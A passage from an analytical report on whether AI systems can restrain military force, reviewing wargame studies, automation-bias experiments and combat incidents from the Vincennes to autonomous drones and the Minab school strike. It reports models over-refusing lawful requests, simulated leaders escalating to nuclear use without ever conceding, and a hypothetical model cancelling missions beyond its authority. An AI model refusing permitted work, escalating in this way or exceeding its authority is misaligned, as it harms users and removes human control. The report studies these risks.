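*Blind Refusal* (Pattison and Manuali, 2026) describes another way in which a model's refusals can fail to reflect its judgment. Pattison and Manuali asked 18 versions of models from seven families for help getting round rules that were unjust or absurd, that came from an illegitimate authority, or that had a justified exception. The models refused 75.4 percent of the time. In most cases they addressed what was wrong with the rule but still declined to help. The study wasn't about armed forces, but it bears on the idea of a machine that disobeys unlawful orders, because such a machine would have to decide that an order doesn't deserve to be followed. These models mostly upheld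 whatever rule was in force. A soldier who asked one of them how to avoid carrying out an illegal order might well be told to comply.

Developers who control a model can also remove most of its refusals with little loss of other abilities, as FitzGerald and colleagues did with one of their own models. They want military models that never refuse, because they think a model must answer any legitimate question from a soldier. That is a reasonable response to a model that turns down 95 percent of lawful questions. But a model that never refuses won't refuse unlawful requests either, so restraint would have to come from somewhere else.

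### Models as leaders in a crisis

Research on whether models advise restraint has mostly used games in which a model plays a country or its leader. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) ran such a game and scored the models' actions for escalation. According to a summary in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026), all five models moved towards greater conflict, and some used nuclear weapons. Rivera and colleagues found it hard to predict when a model would escalate.

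Lamparth and colleagues, also in 2024, compared models with national security experts by giving both the same simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne (2026) reports in *AI Arms and Influence* that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario. They also failed to respond meaningfully when the researchers changed the opponent's characteristics. These results are mainly of historical interest because the models were several generations older than those of 2026.

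Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, ran a longer game with three newer models: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each played the leader of a nuclear superpower. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself. Twelve of the 21 games had an explicit deadline.

In each turn, the model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. It chose from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, described in words without numbers to show which were more severe. Both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident, and only that model was informed.

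| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against rivals, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins against rivals, with deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Reached the level of battlefield nuclear use | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Reached the level of threatening an all-out strike | 64% | 36% | 29% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 14% | 7% |
| Made a concession | Never | Never | Never |

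In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached the level that Payne labels tactical nuclear use, meaning nuclear strikes on a battlefield rather than on an enemy's homeland. This figure may overstate actual use, because his scale ranks a threat of all-out attack above a battlefield strike, so a model could apparently pass that level with only a threat. All-out war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn. GPT-5.2 reached it twice. In his main text, Payne attributes both cases to simulated accidents that escalated an already extreme choice to all-out war, but in some footnotes he describes them as the model's own choice.

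Eight of the options were concessions, ranging from a minimal gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them in 329 turns. The most accommodating choice any model made was to return to the starting position, which accounted for about 7 percent of all choices. When a model made a nuclear move, including a threat, its opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time, and even then it became less aggressive without conceding anything.

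GPT-5.2's behavior changed most with the situation. The median of its highest escalation in each game rose from 175 without a deadline, roughly the level of nuclear posturing, to 900 with one, above an explicit threat of all-out attack. When it played a copy of itself without a deadline, neither side went beyond nuclear signaling in 40 turns, while one side slowly lost territory. Its caution was a disadvantage against other models, which came to predict that it would hold back and escalated as a result.

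An adviser that urges restraint could get its own side into the same trouble. Advice to wait is good when the opponent is also looking for a way out, but it is harmful when the opponent is watching for signs of hesitation.

### How far to trust a game

Payne calls his scenarios deliberately artificial, and for several reasons they may not predict what a model would advise in a real crisis.

A model may treat the exercise as fiction and escalate because a nuclear crisis in which both leaders calmly make small concessions is a dull story. The briefing also gave the leaders personalities. It described one as unpredictable, and Gemini, playing that leader, wrote repeatedly about using an unpredictable reputation as a tool. Payne calls Gemini "The Madman", but some of the behavior behind that name was part of the role it was given.

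The prompts and scoring also favoured action. Each game had a winner, and holding territory counted towards winning. In one scenario the rising power's instructions included a warning that the opportunity might not come again, and Claude cited that line as a reason to press its advantage. A model that never conceded may just have been playing the game well. This doesn't fully explain why the models ignored even token concessions, which Payne finds puzzling.

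The effect of deadlines is less certain than the jump from 175 to 900 suggests, because Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios rather than running each scenario with and without one. The deadline games included fears of a first strike and threats to a regime's survival, which might provoke escalation even without a deadline. The sample is also small, since GPT-5.2's record without a deadline comes from four games against rivals.

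People also escalate crises, and Payne compares GPT-5.2's repeated underestimation of its opponents with the miscalculations of governments before the First World War. His games had no human players, so they can't show that a model would do worse than a cabinet. Lamparth and colleagues did compare models with people, and the models did worse, but the study used one scenario and models that are now old. The historical record doesn't settle the matter either, because nobody has used a nuclear weapon in a crisis between great powers, and that might reflect a strong taboo among leaders or only luck.

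These objections weaken the claim that language models are warlike by nature, but they do little to support relying on the models for restraint. If a model escalates because its instructions stress winning and a closing window of opportunity, a real government could give it the same instructions. Officials in a crisis do face deadlines, and they're more likely to ask how to prevail than how to concede. Küsters and Conradie accept that the relevance of the games to real operations is open to dispute. They conclude only that general training doesn't automatically produce restraint when the stakes are high, which seems right.

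If a model's advice depends on framing, a leader who dislikes its recommendation to wait can manipulate it by describing the situation as more urgent and asking again.

The games provide less evidence about models as advisers than as decision-makers. In one game, Claude wrote that it might be giving too little weight to the risks of escalation, then threatened an all-out nuclear attack in the same turn. Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but still predicted that it would only threaten. Both decisions were failures, but each passage contained a warning that a human reader could have acted on. Measuring how often people would act on such warnings would require a different experiment, in which people make the decisions and the model is instructed to look for reasons not to fight.

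### Advice on whether to go to war

Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, argue that researchers and governments have focused on how AI is used in war and neglected its part in the decision to start one. They describe two ways AI could affect that decision. An automated defence might respond to a cyberattack, or to an encounter with another country's drones, in a way that amounts to starting a war before any leader has considered it. Alternatively, software might give leaders predictions and recommendations while they keep the final say.

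They call the second prospect speculative but expect it soon. Intelligence agencies already use AI to collect and analyse the information that reaches leaders. Contractors working with US special forces have reportedly tested software that predicts enemy attacks. A government that believes its rivals are using such tools will want them too.

Their main worry is that leaders will defer to the model. People already tend to accept a computer's output without checking it enough (automation bias), and a language model's fluent prose can make its advice read as if someone had thought it through. A leader might mistake a recommendation for a considered judgment, or find it convenient to treat the machine as responsible for the result. Rivera and colleagues raised a similar concern in 2024. They thought that using models as advisers was more likely than letting them make decisions, and seemingly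 safer, but that busy officials might come to follow the advice with so little thought that the model would effectively be making the decisions.

Erskine and Miller support this with the strong claim that language models cannot deliberate, understand or reflect and only imitate these things. Payne, however, credits his models with sophisticated reasoning about their opponents. Deference is dangerous whichever view is right. If the models only imitate judgment, leaders will trust them for judgment they lack. If the models do reason well, leaders will have better grounds for trusting them and may check them less, including when they're wrong.

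This concern also remains even with a promise that a human will always decide. A president may be free to choose whether to order an attack, but if software has selected the intelligence, estimated the enemy's intentions and ranked the options, much of the decision has already been made.

The same tools might slow a decision to go to war. Erskine and Miller think the risks of AI are more pressing, but they note that some commentators expect it to have useful or stabilising effects on the nuclear balance. The argument for delay would begin with cases in which governments mistook defensive preparations for the start of an attack. A leader whose advisers all agree may never hear the innocent explanation, or may hear it only from someone too junior to insist. A model can produce that explanation whenever asked, and it has no career to protect. It can also list what evidence would distinguish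 the two possibilities and what the government would expect to see next if the threat were real.

In a scenario about fear of a first strike in Payne's games, Claude wrote that each side might be misreading the other's defensive moves as preparation for an attack, and it de-escalated. So a model can sometimes produce the argument for waiting without anyone asking for it. In other games, Claude identified an equally dangerous spiral but escalated anyway.

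Such advice could lengthen or shorten deliberation, depending on how officials use it. The recorded meetings of President Kennedy's Executive Committee during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 run to 43 hours. In meetings like those, a model could prolong discussion by offering an explanation the participants hadn't considered. It could also shorten discussion if it produced a complete analysis in a minute and everyone felt that the thinking was finished. A government that wanted longer deliberation could require a written case against attacking, and a named official's answer to it, before any order went out. The delay would then come mostly from the procedure, and a staff officer could write the case if the software failed.

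Speed could also put the side using AI for restraint at a disadvantage. If one government pauses to consult its software while its rival automates its response, the rival may see the pause as an opportunity. Erskine and Miller expect competition to push governments to adopt AI quickly, and under that pressure governments are unlikely to choose a tool because it slows them down.

### A model that exceeds its instructions

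A model that only answers questions can do little harm beyond giving bad advice. A model whose job was to hold an order or suspend a drone's mission would need some access to other software, which would let it act. It could judge every strike correctly and still be unsafe if it sometimes exceeded its authority, for example by cancelling a mission when it was only supposed to raise an objection. None of the experiments above measured how often a model would do that.

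## Studies of how people respond to a machine's advice to strike or to stop

A restraint that people can override works only if they accept most of its correct stops, overrule most of its false ones, and keep looking for the unlawful attacks it misses. The earlier example of overridable stops used invented figures for how crews would behave. The closest evidence of how they would actually behave comes from experiments on how people respond to a machine's advice.

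### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output without enough checking. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. A crew makes an error of commission if it fires on an ambulance because software labelled it a troop carrier. It makes an error of omission if it attacks without its usual check of the vehicle because the software gave no warning. Errors of omission are probably the greater danger with automatic restraint, because crews may take the absence of a warning as approval.

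Horowitz and Kahn (2023) describe in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* how failures in the Patriot air-defence missile's automatic tracking and identification contributed to two accidents in 2003 that killed three people. The mistakes were partly human, because the organisation's practice was to use the automatic settings by default.

The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people prefer their own judgment despite evidence that the machine's is better. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the case of the USS Vincennes. It says the ship's combat system correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. If that is right, it weakens Grimal and Pollard's suggestion that a checking program might have saved the airliner, because the crew might have rejected a second machine's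 advice too. A locked stop could have worked better.

People may also learn to ignore a machine that raises too many false alarms, so a crew might ignore one if most of its stops were mistakes. Horowitz and Kahn note that distrust rises after a system fails, even if it is normally very reliable. But a limited search found no experiment on how quickly false stops would lead a military crew to ignore the machine, so this remains a plausible guess.

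A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied. Reducing false stops would therefore make crews more willing to heed the software, but it might also make them less alert to the attacks it missed.

### Friend or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn tested these tendencies on about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used features such as the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. They had five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, then ten test rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer.

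In most rounds, after the participant gave a first answer, a supposed teammate recommended one, and the participant could then switch. The researchers randomly varied whether the teammate was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether its advice was right.

Participants switched in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. Their likelihood of switching on an algorithm's advice depended on their background in AI, which the researchers measured by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated chance of switching was 20 percent for people with the least background, rose to 25 percent as background increased, then fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they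 understand it.

The curve is real but fairly shallow. Switching isn't necessarily a mistake, since the advice was sometimes right. The average participant got only 53 percent of the practice rounds right, when guessing would have given 50, and someone that unsure has good reason to listen to almost any adviser. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how readily people change their answers than of whether they trust machines too much.

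It also provides little evidence about the effect of time pressure. People switched about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds differed in both the time limit and how much of the aircraft was hidden, and they always came last.

### The same test at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with the 702 participants in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

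| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong advice from the algorithm, as a share of all trials analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following the algorithm when its advice was wrong | 8% | 18% |
| Rejected correct advice, as a share of all trials analysed | 44% | 45% |
| Agree that AI is more accurate than people, minus those who disagree | −7 points | +27 points |

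The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians. Kahn and colleagues think military education and lessons on AI may explain this, but accept that they can't prove it. The cadets were much better at recognising the aircraft, although they still followed wrong advice less often after adjusting for practice scores. They also took the test three years after the civilians, by which time far more people had used a chatbot and seen it make mistakes.

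The finding that both groups often rejected correct advice is doubtful. Kahn and colleagues say they kept only trials in which the algorithm contradicted the participant's first answer. But their totals, 1,592 trials for civilians and 516 for cadets, are close to the expected number of all easier rounds with algorithmic advice. For civilians, 702 people × 5 rounds × 4/9 of the test conditions gives 1,560, and the same calculation for cadets gives 524. If the totals include every such round, many of the "rejections" were people keeping a correct answer that the algorithm had confirmed.

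Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers said the adviser had been extensively tested as when they said it was still in testing. It hardly mattered whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm. What they were told about testing made almost no difference to the young civilians. Crews like these cadets might therefore give more weight to software's advice to stop if they had seen good test results for it, which is another reason to obtain the missing error rates for ambulances and surrender.

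Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design couldn't measure errors of omission. These are the errors people worry commanders will make by leaving the search for unlawful strikes to the software.

### Advice to strike and advice to hold fire

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, participants could change their answer, and they then chose whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and the robot had said it could make mistakes. Its opinions were in fact random.

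When the robot disagreed with them, participants reversed their identification 58 percent of the time in a laboratory experiment with 135 people and 67 percent of the time in an online version with 423. Their accuracy in those rounds fell from 72 to 54 percent in the laboratory and from 65 to 41 percent online. The online result was worse than guessing. Online participants deferred nearly as often to a plain machine that displayed its answer in a text box as to a talking humanoid.

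These rates are far higher than those of the West Point cadets. The two experiments counted differently, but a more likely reason is that Holbrook's participants could not check the robot's opinion. The picture no longer showed its symbol, so they had only a shaky memory of it, whereas the cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide. A drone crew facing an automatic stop could look again at the video for a red cross, but would have much more trouble checking a claim that a house was full of civilians.

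Advice to hold fire moved people more than advice to strike. Participants who had first seen enemies were more likely to change their minds than those who had first seen civilians, and the estimates imply that they had roughly double the odds of reversing their decision on whether to fire. This is encouraging for automatic restraint, but it also suggests that people would give in to false stops. Holding fire put the participants in no danger, because nobody they spared could shoot back.

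*Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025) compares the two kinds of advice more directly, and with a military sample. Cadets played drone operators who had to decide whether to attack, given the presence of enemies and the risk to civilians. They worked without AI, with an aggressive AI and with a conservative one. The AI's advice influenced their decisions in the morally difficult cases. The cadets also reported feeling less responsible with either AI, so even a cautious adviser can apparently weaken a person's sense of responsibility. This does not necessarily mean that the person checks less carefully.

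Most of these experiments last minutes, but Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 62 US cadets work for three months in a simulated command post with either a humanoid robot or a human as their adviser. The cadets then faced a written dilemma with five options. Saving all the civilians and sacrificing all the soldiers would kill about 6 million people, and the reverse would kill about 4 million.

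The adviser first recommended minimising total deaths, and 30 of the 62 cadets moved towards sacrificing civilians. It then recommended minimising civilian deaths, and 28 of those 30 changed their answers again. The robot adviser was about as persuasive as the human one, even though some cadets doubted it. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." By the end, about a third of the cadets were more protective of civilians than at the start, and only one was less so.

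Advice to spare civilians was probably less effective than these results suggest. It always came second and often matched what the cadet had chosen before hearing any advice, so some cadets were probably just returning to their own view. Worryingly, nearly half of the cadets could also be talked into killing more civilians, so an adviser with this much influence restrains people only if whoever sets it up wants it to.

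The Horowitz and Kahn, Holbrook, and Tossell studies all asked people for their own answer before giving them advice. That order fits an automatic stop fairly well, because the stop comes after a commander has decided to attack, but it fits targeting software less well, because the software may propose a target before anyone has formed a view. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see an AI's recommendation, citing an experiment on planning healthy meals in which similar measures reduced overtrust.

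### When a machine objects

The most direct evidence would come from an experiment in which soldiers order a strike, software refuses, and the soldiers decide whether to insist. A limited search found no test of a machine veto in a realistic military task, and the closest experiments involve harmless robots.

In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*, people completed tasks with a robot and could then switch it off. When the robot protested, several people left it on. Others took longer to switch it off than people whose robot had stayed silent, but only if their earlier interaction with it had been businesslike. An objection that a robot cannot enforce can therefore still cause delay, at least when people lose nothing by giving in.

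*Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* tested whether people would obey a robot coach. When participants wanted to stop practising a task, the coach asked them to continue, and most did, though they complied more with a human coach. Cadets complied with the robot no more than civilians did, so experience of a chain of command doesn't seem to make people more obedient to a machine with some delegated authority. However, no human superior opposed the coach in the study, whereas a robot that objected to an attack would be contradicting a superior who wanted it.

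A proper test would give trained crews a mixture of correct and false stops, keep the correct ones as rare as they would be in the field, and run long enough for the crews to learn how often the software is wrong. An officer would press them to finish the mission. The researchers would count how often crews overrode each kind of stop, and how many unlawful attacks they noticed when the software did not call for a stop.

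Even that would leave out danger. A volunteer at a screen can't die because a machine wrongly advises stopping, and a frightened crew might override anything that delayed its fire. But stress could also leave people too overloaded to question the machine, so we can't assume that real crews would be harder to restrain than volunteers.

### What the public and officers think

Acceptance also depends on the opinions of people outside the crew. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, including analysing satellite images, recommending evacuation routes, suggesting attacks and destroying enemy units without human intervention.

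The researchers measured principled opposition to lethal autonomy by asking how much people agreed with three statements: that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, that autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms, and that using them is morally unacceptable. In every country, fully autonomous killing was the least acceptable of the six uses. People who agreed with the three statements were more likely to reject it. This is unsurprising because the statements are about nearly the same thing.

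That opposition was not broadly associated with support for the six uses taken together. The best predictor of support was a belief that AI benefits society, followed by hawkish views on military force. Unexpectedly, people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military use, perhaps because they thought it too risky for their country to go without it.

None of the six uses involved restraint, so the survey can't show whether people would support software that stops an attack. Someone who believes that machines should never decide who dies might welcome a program that can only prevent a killing, or might object to a machine making that decision at all. A person who is happy for AI to choose targets might be furious if the software wrongly stopped an attack and soldiers died as a result.

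There is less evidence on officers. Kahn and colleagues asked their cadets about AI in general and found them both more excited about it and more worried about its dangers than the young civilians. Kahn and colleagues also cite surveys by Paul Lushenko, one of them with Robert Sparrow, which found that some military respondents trusted AI in theory but were conservative about how it should be used and overseen. An officer who wants close oversight of AI could be just as suspicious of software that refuses to attack as of software that attacks by itself, but the search found no survey on this question.

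## What has happened in combat

The volunteers in those experiments were never in danger, but on 3 July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes thought they were. They were fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airliners and fighter jets, and flew towards the ship. About seven minutes after take-off, the Vincennes destroyed the airliner with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

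Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the US Navy's investigation, which recovered the recordings from the ship's Aegis combat system. They showed the aircraft climbing steadily along a commercial route and transmitting a civilian identification code. Yet sailors had reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacking fighter might. Fogarty's team concluded that the crew were under stress and had unconsciously fitted the data to an attack they already expected. The displays made the mistake easier because the large screens didn't show altitude, so a sailor had to compare successive numbers on a small one to tell whether an aircraft was climbing.

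Kahn and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they write that the combat system correctly identified the airliner. Its readings were correct, but the crew drew the wrong conclusion from them. A program could have warned that the aircraft was climbing simply by comparing successive altitudes, which makes this a good case for automatic restraint. It is less clear whether the captain would have listened, since the crew had already disregarded accurate numbers.

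### When the machine was wrong

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the software of the American Patriot air-defence system misidentified two friendly jets as missiles, and people accepted its errors. On 23 March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing its crew of two, after the software classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars. On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 that the software had classified as a ballistic missile.

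As an automatic safeguard, the Patriot sent a coded radio challenge to approaching aircraft and treated any that replied correctly as friendly. British investigators concluded that the Tornado's transponder had probably failed, so it sent no reply. They also found that the software's criteria for recognising an anti-radar missile were too broad. The crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The electronic tags that Hinck and colleagues propose for hospitals would be vulnerable to the same kind of transponder failure, because a weapon that spares only sites whose tags reply will attack a hospital whose tag has lost power.

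The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in 2005. It noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, which gave Patriot radars millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile. Even a very low error rate would cause some deaths. The board recommended giving operators more control over the battery.

Twenty years earlier, a Soviet officer had shown what such control can achieve. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched one nuclear missile and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at an early-warning centre near Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, although he was far from certain. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for missile exhaust. In interviews years later, Petrov said he had doubted that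 the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also knew that the warning system was new and that ground radars had detected nothing.

Petrov commanded no missiles, so nobody can know whether a different report from him would have led to a launch. Software could have applied one of his reasons by holding an alarm until both satellites and radar confirmed it. But his guess about how an American president would begin a war relied on knowledge that was not in the warning system.

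Always trusting the machine's data might have saved Flight 655, but it would not have saved the Tornado and would have made the 1983 alarm more dangerous.

### Ten drones near Bakhmut

In June 2026, the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told *New Scientist* about a test two years earlier near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) summarises his account. Ten quadcopters flew to the front autonomously, with no link to an operator or video feed. Piloted drones later inspected the area and found what he called "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

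The claim rests almost entirely on Kokhanovskyy, who has a commercial interest in making the drones seem impressive. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), the Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test and officially prohibits the use of AI in the final stage of an interception. McAuliffe, in an article that Salon republished, notes that some reports describe the drones as preprogrammed, so they may not have chosen their targets at all. If they attacked points that somebody had entered beforehand, they were closer to small cruise missiles than to autonomous weapons. They also may not have been the first of their kind, because Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) mentions that one side in Libya reportedly used an autonomous Turkish drone, the Kargu-2.

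If Kokhanovskyy's account is right, nobody could have called the drones back. He mentions no automatic stop either, and his description makes one unlikely: "Everything it sees will be killed." The only restraint was the choice of area. If a Russian soldier there had tried to surrender, the software would have had to recognise it, which nobody claims it could do, and without video nobody would have found out about the attempt.

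### The V2U loses its radio

Russia's V2U is a small attack drone that has been in combat since February 2025. Ukrainian defence intelligence gave the first detailed description of it after taking apart captured examples. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) quotes the agency as saying that the drone's key feature was its ability to search for and select targets by itself. The drone carried a Chinese minicomputer built around an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small processing module sold for robots.

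According to UNITED24 Media, an operator could still fly that version manually over a Ukrainian mobile-phone network, using a SIM card inside the drone. An operator who was watching could therefore have steered it away from a mistake while the connection lasted. But McAuliffe reports that examples Ukraine recovered in late 2025 no longer had the equipment for such a link, so later V2Us appear to have given humans less ability to intervene than earlier ones.

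In the CSIS study *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, Bondar (2026) concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous drone. She cites the V2U's missing communications, its onboard computer and its behaviour in battle, which includes selecting targets independently and flying in groups in which the drones seem to follow one another by visual markings. She drew on Russian documents, more than 150 Telegram channels and interviews with Ukrainian soldiers. "Likely" seems right because a missing antenna is good evidence that nobody was steering, but a drone without one could also be flying to a fixed point. The case that the V2U selects its own targets depends more on the software and on what witnesses saw.

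There were also reasons to doubt how well such drones worked. The Institute for the Study of War reported that both armies had struggled to bring machine-learning drones to the front in 2024 and early 2025, and had expanded their use of fibre-optic drones instead. Russia's Lancet-3 reportedly had trouble with its automatic lock-on.

Bondar writes that Russia kept developing the V2U despite civilian casualties. Her finding implies that any automatic restraint on board was inadequate, but public descriptions of the V2U don't mention one.

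### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The best-documented case is the attack on a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. The *New York Times* published the main investigation in August, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises its evidence. The drone was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing model. It flew in a group of about six, none of which emitted radio signals. Investigators found no antennas for contact with an operator. The drone's computer was unencrypted, so they could examine the terrain pictures it used for navigation and the code that listed the kinds of object it should attack.

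From this they inferred that people had programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, where its software would choose an exact target, probably a propane tank. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, the drone failed to clear an apartment building on the way, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

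Nearly all of this comes from one side of the war, Ukrainian officials and specialists, and Outlook India notes that Russia has not publicly confirmed it. But reporters photographed computers inside two other drones that had struck the city, and Nvidia confirmed that they were Jetson Orins. The published article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, so outsiders have to rely on the investigators' claim that it carried the same equipment and software.

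Bondar called the attack the first documented case in which a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killed civilians, although her study had already mentioned civilian casualties from the V2U. She may have been distinguishing deaths from injuries, or a documented case from earlier reports.

The three people died because of a navigation failure, and better recognition of civilians might not have saved them. MinAI, for instance, would have checked for a red cross or a surrender as the drone approached its target. A fuse that armed only when the drone reached its target might have prevented the explosion, although the drone could have killed even more people if it had then blown up a propane tank. People decided before launch to attack a petrol station in a city, and that decision put civilians at risk.

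Zaporizhzhia's defenders have since put up roughly 240 miles of netting and propped plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the drones' recognition software. If the sheets work, they cause a welcome false stop, in which a drone doesn't attack a target it was meant to hit. But the drone may then choose another target.

Ukraine is testing similar weapons. Its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said in July that a drone with no radio link had chosen its own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea. The targets reportedly included fuel stores and military equipment, and no one has reported deaths.

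| Case | Main source of the claim | Automatic stop | Human recall after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test near Bakhmut, 2024 | One drone maker; no official confirmation | None reported | Impossible, by his account |
| V2U as described in mid-2025 | Ukrainian defence intelligence | None reported | Possible over a mobile network |
| V2U recovered in late 2025 | Ukrainian analysis, which Bondar finds persuasive | None reported | Apparently impossible |
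| Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | Ukrainian officials and investigators; no Russian confirmation | None reported | Apparently impossible |

Investigators who read the Zaporizhzhia drone's code described what it was programmed to attack. They reported no list of things it should avoid, but that doesn't prove there was none. They may not have looked for one or thought it worth mentioning.

### Twenty seconds per name in Gaza

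Targeting software leaves the final decision to people, so they have more opportunities to stop an attack. The most detailed allegations about how Israeli forces used those opportunities in Gaza come from *"Lavender"*, a 2024 investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham for *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers described a program called Lavender that estimated how likely each person was to belong to an armed group. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war.

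According to the officers, a check had found that Lavender was wrong about 10 percent of the time. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At that speed, an officer could approve 180 names an hour, about 18 of them mistakes at that error rate. Confirming that the target was male would catch a mistake only if the program had marked a woman or if a woman now had the intended man's phone, so it would miss a male teacher or policeman whom the software had confused with a fighter.

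The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict who was one, and said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence. According to Outlook India, the military maintains that analysts identify the targets, authorised officers approve them and commanders decide whether to strike. This account contradicts the officers' description of the software, but it doesn't rule out their claim that approving a name could take 20 seconds.

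Human Rights Watch examined four Israeli digital tools and concluded that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, which raised the risk of unlawful attacks. One tool used mobile-phone data to monitor whether people had left an area. Such a tool could restrain an attack by showing that a neighbourhood was still full. But if a family's phone battery was dead, or eight people shared one phone, an occupied building would look emptier than it was. The tool would therefore tend to miss cases where an attack should be stopped, and would miss more of them as the war cut off electricity and phone service.

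No one has publicly checked the officers' account or the military's denial against Israel's targeting records. A limited search found no documented case in which one of these tools stopped a strike.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died.

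President Trump initially blamed Iran, but by early March a preliminary military inquiry had found that the United States was probably responsible. An official told The Intercept (2026) that the military had mistaken the school for part of a neighbouring naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. US Central Command, which ran the campaign, received the full investigation in April. By 21 September, the Pentagon had not released it and the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility. What follows therefore comes mostly from officials who spoke anonymously.

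The school stood on land that had once belonged to the base. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says that satellite pictures showed a single compound in 2013, but a fence and a separate entrance in 2016. By 2018, a football field and brightly painted structures were visible. In 2019 an American analyst noted changes to the site, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation. But the note went into a separate system, and the main targeting database still listed the site as a military facility.

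This would also have defeated many of the automatic checks engineers have proposed. A program that compared each target with the database would have approved the school. A no-strike list protects a school only if somebody has added the school to it, and a limited search found no public account of whether anyone had. A missile designed to detect red crosses would have detected none. Some versions of the Tomahawk can be redirected in flight, but that helps only if somebody knows the missile is heading for a school.

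#### A warning that commanders ignored

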